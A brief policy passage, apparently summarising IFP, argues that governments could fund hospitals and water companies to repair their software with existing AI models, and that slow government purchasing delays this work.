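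A project that also improves general AI ability is acceptable if it improves protection much more. A government that wanted to limit gains in general ability could pay hospitals and water companies to repair their software with existing AI models, instead of paying developers to build better ones. Slow government purchasing often delays this work, and IFP says officials could start to fix that now.
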